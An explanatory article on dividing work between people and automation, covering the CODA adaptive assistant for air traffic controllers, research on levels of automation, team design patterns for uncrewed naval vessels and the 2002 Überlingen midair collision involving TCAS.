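Proactive-Light corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, and Proactive-Strong to level 6. Veyrié and colleagues call the design a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation, because the machine can start a change and the controller can refuse or reverse it.

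Three indices, each with three possible values for the present and three for the future, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The project also groups these with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation to increase, reduce or maintain automation. The answers, such as "traffic is predicted to be high", also serve as an explanation for the recommendation. To help tune the rules, the project collected 215 judgements about particular combinations from its partners, students and expert controllers.

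CODA's published rules are inconsistent in two places. CODA can enter Proactive-Strong only if its readiness estimate is reliable. Without a reliable estimate, the main description still allows Proactive-Light, but the list of transitions returns CODA to Manual. The paper's worked example also requires signs that the controller has less spare capacity before CODA enters Proactive-Strong, but the formula allows heavy traffic alone to trigger that mode, even if a reliable estimate shows that the controller is coping well. Anyone testing CODA would need to know which rules the software followed.

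### What CODA may not take over

CODA supports routine tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code (which identifies it on radar), assigning a standard arrival route, providing standard information and preparing a handover to another sector. It may not take over:

- detecting or resolving conflicts
- turns, altitude changes or speed changes that keep aircraft separated or manage a queue
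- clearances that put an aircraft in a holding pattern
- emergencies
- any other instruction whose content or timing affects separation

If a flight is in a known or suspected conflict, CODA leaves all of that flight's tasks to the controller. For other flights, the assistant can take a task only if it is limited in time and consequences and the controller can see, interrupt and reverse it.

These rules depend on the purpose of an action as well as its type. CODA may help with a speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not with the same change meant to keep two aircraft apart. The DEMA participants made a similar distinction between checking for restricted areas and checking for conflicts.

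Software cannot easily recognise a controller's purpose. A controller might delay a routine instruction to keep options open for sequencing aircraft, or because two aircraft could come into conflict later, but CODA would detect only an unfinished task. Veyrié and colleagues expect the controller to reject or take back the task in such cases, which adds to the controller's work.

In the prototype, "taking over" a task means only that the task moves to CODA's side of the display, and the controller can see why it moved and reclaim it. This does not authorise CODA to give pilots unrestricted instructions. If CODA only prepares an instruction that the controller still has to read out, the transfer saves less work than it appears to on the display.

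### One traffic peak

Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a sector that is about to receive several aircraft while two coordination tasks and one information task are waiting. The following table uses CODA's rules to extend this example through a full traffic peak, assuming CODA has a reliable readiness estimate until traffic falls again.

| Situation | Mode | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts |
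|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic is light | Manual | The controller watches the traffic; CODA monitors the three indices | Controller | Controller |
| Several aircraft will soon enter and three routine tasks are waiting | Proactive-Light | CODA predicts the peak and marks the tasks it could take | The controller approves or rejects each transfer | CODA handles the approved tasks |
| Traffic and task load are high, and the controller has less capacity to spare | Proactive-Strong | CODA identifies another suitable task | CODA, unless the controller vetoes the transfer | CODA |
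| Two of the new aircraft may come into conflict | Proactive-Strong | The controller, with the existing conflict tools | Controller | The controller handles both flights; CODA can still help with others |
| Traffic falls | Proactive-Light, then Manual | CODA detects the lower load | The controller again approves transfers, then assigns all tasks | CODA handles approved tasks, then the controller takes over |

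The important change is that a controller who is too busy to respond keeps a task in the second row but loses it in the third.

The safeguard on readiness could cause trouble at the peak. If a sensor came loose, CODA would lose its reliable estimate and have to leave Proactive-Strong. Requests for approval, or the tasks themselves, would then return to the controller just when the controller had the least time for them. It might be safer to return them gradually, for example by letting CODA finish the tasks it had already started.

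### What the controllers required

The project held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert en-route controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience. Four attended the first workshop, two the second and two the third. Three student controllers and two engineering students also took part.

Controllers disagreed with the designers most clearly about the veto. The prototype gave controllers 5 seconds, which they considered much too short. They suggested that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it.

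Even 15 seconds is short, because a single radio exchange could take up much of it. The right to reclaim a task may therefore matter more than the exact length of the veto period, since the controller can use it without having noticed the transfer immediately.

The controllers also wanted advance notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan. They asked for a timeline covering 5 to 6 minutes into the past and future, and said that three minutes becomes uncomfortable. This is hard to provide in a system that responds to the controller's readiness as well as traffic, because flight plans help predict when aircraft will enter a sector but not how tired the controller will be.

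Other requirements concerned how much CODA displays. The controllers wanted to know what it was doing and what its task codes meant without spending time checking it. They preferred a simple "fatigue" alert, with details available on request, to a continuous display of their mental state, and suggested that CODA could also alert a supervisor. They wanted a symbol on the radar screen next to anything CODA had changed.

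They asked for training and a demonstration in 5 to 10 minutes of heavy traffic. They also recommended using CODA in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills. Moderate use may conflict with the automatic triggers, which would activate the assistant every day in a sector that is busy every day.

The project used these comments to revise the display and the rules. The comments show what a few experienced instructors would accept, but the strongest criticism of the 5-second veto came from a workshop with only two controllers. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether CODA reduced workload or improved performance, leaving those questions to separate trials.

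### Experiments with changing automation

Some earlier experiments did measure the effects of adaptive automation on air traffic tasks. David Kaber, who has defended levels of automation, published one with colleagues in 2005. Forty people performed a simulated air traffic control task in two 20-minute trials. The researchers measured workload with a secondary task and switched automation on and off according to the result. Depending on the group, the automation helped people acquire information, analyse it, make decisions or carry out actions. A comparison group worked manually throughout.

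Performance was better with adaptive automation than with fully manual control. People adapted better when the automation took over sensory or physical work, such as carrying out actions, than when it took over analysis or decisions. The differences were clearest when participants had to return to manual work. This gives some support to CODA's focus on routine tasks, although the simulation was much simpler than a real sector.

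CODA's readiness index builds on a different line of research, which uses brain activity to trigger automation. In 2016, Pietro Aricò and colleagues tested such a system with 12 student controllers in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. The students handled traffic scenarios with and without adaptive support. The support came on mainly when demand was high, and it reduced their mental workload. But the study didn't test the same support left on continuously, so it doesn't show that adaptive support is better than continuous support.

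In 2019, Gianluca Di Flumeri and colleagues tested 14 professional controllers in two realistic scenarios with a highly automated system. The automation stayed fixed in one scenario and adapted in the other to the controllers' vigilance, estimated from brain activity and eye movements. Vigilance fell during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive version counteracted this by keeping the controllers more involved.

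This result raises a problem for CODA, whose readiness index includes overload as well as low vigilance and drowsiness. A high value always pushes CODA towards doing more. An overloaded controller probably needs to hand over some work, but one whose attention has drifted in quiet traffic may need more to do, and CODA could instead take away some of their few remaining tasks. Separate indices for overload and low vigilance would let CODA respond differently to each.

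All three experiments were small, and each tested particular kinds of support. Evidence about adaptation is also limited outside air traffic control. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and concluded that research often neglects adaptability.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Both designs also depend on what happens when the automation fails. One influential claim is that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people perform worse when it stops working or makes a mistake. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to taller trees falling harder when they are cut down.

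The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others, which combined 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it automated more of a given stage of work, or if it also automated later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. They calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

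| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | −0.34 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the effects were in direction, not how large they were. The result for performance after a failure comes from nine of the experiments.

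The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured this, so the boundary is less certain than it would be with such a strong correlation across all six.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis mostly covers students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and in those the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance varied widely. It was +1 for airline pilots, 0 in two other experiments and −0.82 in the fourth. Metzger and Parasuraman's study of en-route controllers, which bears most directly on air traffic control, was the only one of the four to measure performance after a failure. It found no correlation between the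 degree of automation and any measure.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the claim with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with help from a computerised system at three degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close.

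More automation did not significantly affect how well the crews dealt with the valve, and their situation awareness improved. In an earlier preview of what appears to be the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a large effect on awareness. The partial eta-squared was 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounted for roughly 30% of the variation left after removing the effects of other factors. They concluded that the trade-off model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

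Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation that supported the operators kept working. More support might well help people to deal with a fault in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked which plant parameters were important, not what their values were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
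- With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so the experiment could not test the whole trade-off.

The first objection is the strongest because it concerns what the experiment tested. The finding is still useful, since real operators often have to handle process faults while their tools still work. But it doesn't show that they would cope equally well if the tools misled them. The objection about size also limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a significant difference.

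Skraaning and Jamieson responded in 2024 by widening the definition of automation failure to include cases where the automation works as designed but receives wrong data, or where people misunderstand what it is doing. Such failures are more realistic than a tool that stops working, and experiments have rarely covered them.

Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have produced conflicting results. He also agrees with Jamieson and Skraaning that research should move from artificial tasks to real operating environments, and that teamwork and trust affect the outcome. He still defends the levels because, as Nylin and colleagues summarise his argument, engineers eventually have to know who should do what in each situation, and levels are a convenient way to specify this. CODA's three modes, for example, are levels of automation that set out when the assistant needs approval.

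### How the findings apply to the two designs

The Reduced Autonomy Workspace is more exposed to the trade-off. Its automation chooses and carries out solutions to conflicts, so it is well past the boundary in the meta-analysis, and the controller isn't expected to monitor it. If the automation missed a conflict, the controller might have to understand the situation from scratch with only minutes left. The simulator results from the nuclear plant are weak evidence that the controller would cope, because the support system there never failed.

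CODA is not allowed to take over separation, which limits the damage from a failure. Proactive-Strong lets the assistant choose which tasks to take, but an error would usually mean a late handover or missing information, and the controller would still be handling the traffic. Small errors could add up during a peak, though, especially if the controller assumed that CODA had finished a task when it hadn't.

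None of the experiments in the meta-analysis settles how people cope when the division of work keeps changing. Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA's adaptive modes with fixed ones. To also test recovery, researchers could make CODA falsely mark a handover as complete and measure how long controllers took to notice in each condition. They could also feed CODA a wrong but apparently reliable readiness estimate, so that it took on too much or too little work while appearing to function normally.

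## Assigning roles aboard an uncrewed naval vessel

Before anyone builds an assistant such as CODA, its future users, engineers and managers have to agree on who will do what. Team design patterns are diagrams for that discussion, showing how people and machines divide their work and how the division changes. Unlike the Joint Control Framework's Score, which charts a particular episode, a pattern describes an arrangement that designers can reuse.

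Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, developed most of these patterns. In 2026 a TNO group applied them to a fleet of uncrewed surface vessels that an operator supervises.

### Heads, blocks and arrows

Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO and Matthew Johnson, an American researcher on human-robot teamwork, published the pattern language in 2019. According to slides from that year by van Diggelen (2019), *Human and AI*, the diagrams should be simple enough for everyone involved in a project but structured enough to turn into a formal specification. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, explain the main elements:

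- A round figure is a human, and a rectangular one is an agent.
- A block that a figure lifts is a task. If two figures lift the same block, they do the task jointly.
- A dashed arrow between two figures means that one observes the other.
- A pattern can have several phases. A solid arrow between phases means an immediate transition, and a dashed one means a delay of days or longer.

The filling of a figure's head can also show what kind of work it does. Solid filling stands for work on the task itself, and dotted filling for indirect work such as supervising. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, use this in a pattern called phased autonomy. Drawn for steering a vessel, it might look like this from left to right:

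1. **Manual.** The human's head is solid, because the operator is steering. The machine only carries out commands.
2. **Handover.** Both heads are partly filled. The operator gives the machine a course and points out nearby traffic, and the machine confirms that it can continue.
3. **Highly autonomous.** The machine's head is solid. A small part of the human's head is dotted, because the operator still monitors the machine in case manual steering has to resume.

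The drawing includes the time a handover takes and the attention that even a highly autonomous vessel requires from its operator, both of which designers often overlook. In the formal version, a number from 0 to 1 can express how engaged each party is in a task. If monitoring one vessel took 0.1 of the operator's attention, monitoring ten would take all of it.

Each pattern also lists its requirements, advantages and disadvantages, which are hypotheses until somebody tests them. Van der Waa and colleagues tested three patterns in a simulated pandemic, in which experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor and worked with an agent to assign patients to intensive care, a ward or home. The agent advised in one pattern and made every decision in another. In the third, called dynamic task allocation, it passed morally difficult decisions to the human and made the rest itself. The nurses felt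 in control when they could quickly see the consequences of decisions, but less so when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task but called them useful afterwards.

The study also shows that a diagram can look the same whether the agent's rule is good or bad. In dynamic task allocation, one of the agent's blocks is identifying moral decisions. The agent did this by scoring patients, and it passed a decision to the nurse when two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. The score combined symptoms with the nurse's earlier answers about giving priority by age, profession, gender and family situation. A patient with severe symptoms who was disfavoured by all four preferences would score 2 instead of 3, and the agent would choose an ordinary ward without treating this as a moral decision, though the nurse could still step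 in.

### Eight levels and a four-step loop

Military planners often describe decisions as an OODA loop of four steps: observe (gather information), orient (work out what it means), decide and act. These steps nearly match the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used to split up levels of automation.

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) based their patterns on a 2003 NASA scale that combines the loop with eight levels of automation. They named each level, as other researchers have named the roles of people who use software agents, and added whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop takes an active part in the steps, a human on the loop monitors and can intervene, and a human out of the loop can do neither.

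| Level | Name | Who does what | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The human does everything without automation | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | The human does every step, with automation as a tool | In |
| 3 | Informed | The human creates and assigns tasks; the automation carries them out under strict supervision | In |
| 4 | Task delegation | The automation proposes tasks and the human selects one; if time runs out, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal | In |
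| 5 | Play delegation | The human sets goals and constraints; the automation picks a ready-made plan, which the human has a limited time to veto | On |
| 6 | Goal delegation | The human sets goals; the automation creates and ranks tasks and starts the best one; the human can intervene only after that | On |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The human sets a mission goal, hears from the automation only if the situation requires it, and can override a decision only once it is under way | On |
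| 8 | Mission delegation | The human sets a mission goal and has no further contact | Out |

Levels 4 and 5 are less distinct than their labels, because at both levels the automation acts if the operator stays silent for long enough. Level 4 counts as "in the loop" because the operator is supposed to choose among the proposals, but an operator who is busy with another vessel has no more influence than at level 5. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, both would come closest to level 6.

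### Three patterns for one fleet

Van Tuijn and colleagues first designed two uniform patterns, which keep the same level throughout the loop. They chose task delegation (level 4) for the near future and goal delegation (level 6) for the more distant future. They later added a pattern that mixes the two.

| Step | Task delegation | Goal delegation | Mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The automation highlights important data but leaves the rest visible | The automation filters and prioritises the data | As in goal delegation, with details on demand |
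| Orient | Both interpret the situation, but the automation's ranking counts for more | The automation interprets the situation | The automation labels the situation and gives reasons; the operator can check the unfiltered data |
| Decide | The automation proposes tasks and the operator selects one | The automation selects the task it ranks highest | The automation ranks actions and explains the ranking; the operator can overrule it with a new action |
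| Act | The automation carries out the selected task, or its own proposal if time runs out | The automation acts and informs the operator, who can then intervene | Critical actions work as in task delegation, routine ones as in goal delegation |

Suppose a patrolling vessel detects an unknown speedboat. Under task delegation, the operator would look at the highlighted data and choose between, say, following the boat and warning it off. Under goal delegation, the vessel might already be following it by the time the operator heard about it. In the mixed pattern, the vessel would steer clear of other traffic by itself and label the speedboat as a possible threat, but it would ask the operator before doing anything that could escalate the encounter.

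Two experts in naval operations judged interfaces for the uniform patterns, using a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear preference, because each pattern had strengths in different situations. Van Tuijn and colleagues then designed the mixed pattern. Two other experts judged it in a similar way and preferred different levels for different steps of the loop, depending on the context.

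The automation should handle the many detections from several vessels, leaving the operator free to make decisions that depend on the mission and its rules. The mixed pattern also lowers the level of automation where choosing actions begins, the boundary that seemed riskiest in the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues.

Four experts are very few, though, and the paper reports no scores or side-by-side comparison of the mixed pattern with the uniform ones. The designers also made the mixed interface last, so it could have benefited from what they had learned. Van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not yet fully evaluated the claims for it.

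A larger study supports part of the result. In *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021) asked 19 senior firefighters about agents that inform, advise or decide during a chemical accident. Fourteen wanted the agent to advise on whether to alert the public, and 14 were willing to let it decide whether to warn team members inside the danger zone. For moving the measurement teams, no agent was clearly preferable. The firefighters answered an online questionnaire, without the pressure of a real incident, and saw only what working with the deciding agent would have looked like.

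Their answers support varying the level by type of decision, as the mixed pattern does by treating critical and routine actions differently. They provide less evidence about varying it from one step of the loop to the next.

### When the countdown ends

The mixed pattern is seriously ambiguous about the last step. The team design pattern allows safety-critical or escalatory actions only after a human approves them. The interaction design pattern, a second document that specifies what passes between the operator and the vessel, also allows them when a visible countdown expires without an answer.

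If the vessel acts when a countdown expires, an operator who is distracted for a minute could in effect authorise an escalation. The same question arose with DEMA's timers for air traffic controllers, but a warning shot is harder to undo than a change of route. Treating silence as refusal would prevent accidental escalation, but a vessel under attack might then do nothing because its operator is busy or the radio link has failed. Defence and escalation probably need different defaults, so the designers would need to separate them.

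Before a mission, the operator's organisation can choose the execution modes and lock critical tasks into the human-approved mode. In the current interaction pattern, that mode includes the countdown, so the lock does not guarantee human approval. Still, these choices let people exercise control well before the vessel sails. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that human control over military systems should include such earlier choices as well as control in the moment, and that several people may share it.

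Van Tuijn and colleagues list three disadvantages of the mixed pattern. Operators may lose track of which mode is active, the extra modes make development harder, and heavy automation early in the loop may lead operators to rely on it too much. This last problem could undermine the approval step. If the automation labels a fishing boat as a threat and filters out the evidence against that label, the operator will choose among responses to a threat that doesn't exist. The operator could find the missing evidence in the unfiltered data, but would need a reason to look there.

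### Who can do it, and who can help

A level of automation describes each party's share of the work but little of what each needs from the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed interdependence analysis in *Coactive Design* to identify those needs. They distinguish hard interdependence, where one party can't do the job without the other, from soft interdependence, where it could but would do better with help. In soft interdependence, the help can be as simple as a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain.

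The analyst breaks a task into the capacities it requires, then considers each party in turn as the performer and the other as the supporter. Four colours record the assessment, with different meanings for the two roles:

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make it more reliable |
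| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The following table applies the method to the speedboat. The ratings are assumed for illustration, and a real analysis would need evidence about the particular vessel and crew.

| Required capacity | Vessel performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Vessel supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the boat | Yellow: waves can hide small boats from radar | Yellow: can check the camera | Orange: has no view of the sea | Orange: has to send sensor data |
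| Identify it | Yellow: may confuse similar boats | Yellow: notices odd behaviour | Yellow: may be tired or busy | Yellow: compares it with known boats |
| Decide whether to warn it off | Orange: can't judge the political context | Orange: has to supply that judgement | Green | Green: ranks the options quickly |
| Steer clear | Green | Red: the radio link is too slow | Yellow: the link may fail | Yellow: avoids a collision if it does |

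The table shows several workable arrangements, while a team design pattern shows only one of them. The table also shows where an arrangement would be fragile. For example, if the vessel avoids collisions by itself, nobody can help when it makes a mistake.

After choosing which relationships to support, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. If the vessel identifies boats with the operator's help, the requirements might be as follows:

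- **Observe:** The operator can see the camera image, the vessel's label and its confidence in that label. The vessel registers whether the operator has checked it.
- **Predict:** The operator knows what the vessel will do if the label stays as it is, and when. The vessel has an estimate of how soon the operator can answer.
- **Direct:** The operator can correct the label or send the vessel closer. The vessel can ask the operator to look at a particular boat.

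These requirements apply in both directions, so they concern the vessel's software as much as the operator's screen. Johnson and colleagues don't try to maximize each one, because too much information can also be a problem.

The colours rate capacity but not authority. The operator's green for the warning decision means the operator is able to make it, but the navy might still reserve it for a commander. Johnson and colleagues used their method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response competition with 26 teams from eight countries. A team's result there also depends on its programming and operators, so it is only indirect evidence about the method.

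### Simulating the coordination

Neither the patterns nor the table shows whether the parties can coordinate quickly enough. The diagram is the same whether one vessel sends a request or three do at once. Suppose the countdown lasts 60 seconds and the operator needs 25 seconds to judge each request. Three simultaneous requests will take the operator 75 seconds, so the third vessel will act without an answer.

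*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) adds time by simulating the work. Its Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit represents the work as a network of resources, such as a map of obstacles, and functions that use or change them, such as planning a path. Two layers hold the resources and functions of the task. Two more treat coordination as work that somebody has to do, with resources such as the operator's awareness of what the robot is doing and functions such as monitoring the robot. For each function, the designer can separately specify who is able to perform it, who may perform it and who is accountable for the outcome.

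In the demonstration, a ground robot and a remote operator share control as the robot crosses the debris of a nuclear power plant after an earthquake. The robot drives, the operator points the camera, and either can plan the path, locate obstacles or work out where the robot is.

IJtsma and Hargis first compared ways of dividing these three shared functions without simulation. They used modularity, a measure of how well a division keeps closely connected work with one party. Two divisions tied for the best score, 0.082: having the operator do all three functions, and having the robot do only the path planning. The worst score, −0.163, came from having the operator do only the path planning, which depends on information that the robot would keep updating. A lower score suggests that the operator and robot would need to coordinate more, although nobody measured this with real operators.

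The simulation then adds a limit on how old information may be when someone uses it:

1. The robot reaches a waypoint and needs the next one from the planned path.
2. The toolkit checks the path's age. If the limit is 20 seconds and the path is 25 seconds old, someone has to plan again first.
3. Planning requires the obstacle map, so the toolkit checks its age too, and continues back through the network until everything is recent enough.
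4. Whenever one party uses information that the other updated last, the toolkit counts an exchange between them.

IJtsma and Hargis ran 135 simulations of a robot, combining 15 limits on how old its path could get, from 0 to 70 seconds, with nine planning distances, from 2.5 to 20 metres. The robot drove into an unsafe area if the path became too old. If the limit was stricter than necessary, the robot stayed safe but the two parties exchanged more information. Planning further ahead allowed older paths and fewer exchanges, so designers should help the robot's operator look further ahead. They should also plan for smoke or darkness, when the operator can't.

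The paper shows two runs in detail. In one, the path could be at most 35 seconds old before the robot got into trouble. In the other, with planning 15 metres ahead, the limit was 100 seconds, which is outside the stated range, and the paper doesn't explain why. If these limits are right, the operator would have to plan about 17 times in ten minutes in the first run and about 6 times in the second. The longer distance would save the operator time only if each plan took less than about three times as long to make, and the simulation doesn't cover that.

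The simulation leaves this out because it assumes that whoever performs a function does so instantly and without mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis made this assumption deliberately, reasoning that a strategy that is difficult for perfect agents will certainly be difficult for real ones. But a strategy that is easy for perfect agents may still be difficult for real ones. The simulated naval operator would answer all three vessels instantly, so a designer would have to add the 25 seconds per request before the simulation could show the problem. IJtsma and Hargis suggest adding delays and errors in later versions, and comparing the designs that people produce with and without the toolkit.

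## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a controller and an automatic system gave opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, partly because of delays and errors. A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. They were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

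The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, an automatic system on board told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The automatic system was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last layer of protection, after route design and air traffic control. TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest.

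At the altitude of these flights, TCAS issued a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the crew to another aircraft, up to 48 seconds before the closest point. Up to 35 seconds before it, TCAS issued a *resolution advisory*, which tells the crew how to climb or descend. Like the "pull up" warning, a resolution advisory leaves the pilot to carry out a decision made by the machine. TCAS chooses one as follows:

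1. It projects both flight paths forward and tests a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds.
2. It picks the direction that would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft.
3. It picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that would leave enough distance.
4. If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend".

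The Tupolev had the lower address, so by this rule its unit would have chosen first. The Tupolev was also about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, so TCAS directed it to climb and the Boeing to descend. If the Boeing had been higher, TCAS would probably have directed the Tupolev to descend, as the controller did.

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed the advisories. The message between the aircraft coordinates only the advisories, so the larger reduction depends on both crews following them.

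### The last minutes

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the flights from cockpit recordings, radar and data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC. The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich 21 seconds later, when the two aircraft were at the same altitude and about 64 nautical miles apart. The controller did not notice the conflict, because he was also handling a delayed Airbus A320 on its approach to Friedrichshafen.

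The Tupolev's crew spotted the Boeing on their TCAS display at 21:33:18 and began discussing where it was. The controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to preserve the required separation, but he gave the order a minute after that. By then, the Boeing's copilot had left his seat to go to the lavatory.

The following timeline of the last 50 seconds is this report's own reconstruction from the investigators' data. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) also gives a timeline, from the viewpoints of the controller and both crews.

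| Party | 21:34:42–21:34:55 | 21:34:56–21:35:02 | 21:35:03–21:35:18 | 21:35:19–21:35:32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Notices the conflict; at 34:49 starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Gets no reply from the Tupolev; misses an audible conflict alert at 35:00 | Repeats the order; gives the Boeing's position as ahead to the right, when it is to the left; sees the Tupolev descending and turns to the Airbus | Is busy with the Airbus and misses the Boeing's report |
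| Tupolev crew | Hear the traffic advisory; the captain orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | Begin descending as TCAS says "climb"; the copilot points this out, but the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | Acknowledge the repeated order and descend faster | Hear "increase climb" at 35:24; the copilot repeats it, but the descent continues |
| Boeing crew | Hear the traffic advisory; the copilot starts back to his seat | The captain switches off the autopilot and begins descending | The copilot sees the Tupolev; the captain follows the advisory to descend faster | Report a "TCAS descent" at 35:19; push the nose fully down about two seconds before impact |
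| TCAS | Issues traffic advisories in both cockpits at 34:42, with the aircraft 9.9 nautical miles apart | Issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing at 34:56, at 7.1 miles | Issues "increase descent" to the Boeing at 35:10, at 4.3 miles | Issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev at 35:24, at 1.5 miles |

The next table, also the author's own, compares the information behind each decision.

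| Party | Available information | Decision | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Radio calls and a radar picture that updated every 12 seconds | Send the Tupolev down; then treat the conflict as solved | TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, and the Boeing was descending |
| Tupolev crew | Both orders, the TCAS display and the Boeing's lights | Follow the controller | The Boeing had the opposite advisory and was following it |
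| Boeing crew | Their advisory, the TCAS display and the controller's calls to the Tupolev | Follow TCAS | The Tupolev's crew had rejected their advisory |
| TCAS | Both aircraft's altitudes and relative positions | Send the aircraft in opposite directions | The controller's order and the crews' intentions |

Both crews were on the same radio frequency, so each could have learned what the other was doing. The Boeing's captain could hear the order to the Tupolev, but he was flying alone and his own advisory came during the last second of that order. The Tupolev's crew could have heard the Boeing report its descent 13 seconds before the collision, but none of them reacted, either because the message was hard to understand or because they were under too much stress to take it in.

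### Why two workable orders caused a collision

Either order could have prevented the collision. A Eurocontrol analysis for the investigation found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately, at the required rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If each crew had taken five seconds to respond, the aircraft would have been about 1,500 feet apart vertically when their paths crossed.

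The controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation, but BFU concluded that it too would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

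TCAS tracked both aircraft as they descended and could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. They were descending almost together, so they never met this condition. Engineers had developed a change to the logic before the accident. Eurocontrol's analysis found that with this change TCAS would have issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A later form of the change became part of TCAS version 7.1.

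The order of events helps explain why the Tupolev crew followed the controller rather than TCAS. They had been watching the other aircraft for more than a minute, and the controller's instruction to descend seemed to settle what to do about it. They had already begun descending when TCAS told them to climb, and the controller then repeated his order. The investigators assume that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

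The cockpit hierarchy probably mattered too. The captain was an instructor supervising the pilot who was flying. The copilot sat behind them and had no official role on this flight. He mentioned the climb advisory twice, but nobody discussed his objection. The crew's training had covered TCAS in theory and on the ground, but not in a simulator.

### What the rules and manuals said

The rules did not make it clear enough which order had priority. Many of them came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards.

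| Source | Instruction to pilots | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO flight procedures | Use the advisories, but keep "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict | Left the choice to the pilot |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Avoid manoeuvring against an advisory | Clear, but in a document mainly about technical specifications |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Follow the advisory, even against a clearance, except in an emergency | Also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could imply that the controller came first |
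| Tupolev operations manual | Treat the controller's instructions as a main protection against collisions; never manoeuvre against an advisory | No clear answer if the two conflicted |
| Boeing operator's manual | Never manoeuvre against an advisory | Allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if they had identified the traffic and were certain that they could stay on course |
| Guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities | Follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's order | Had no legal force for either operator |

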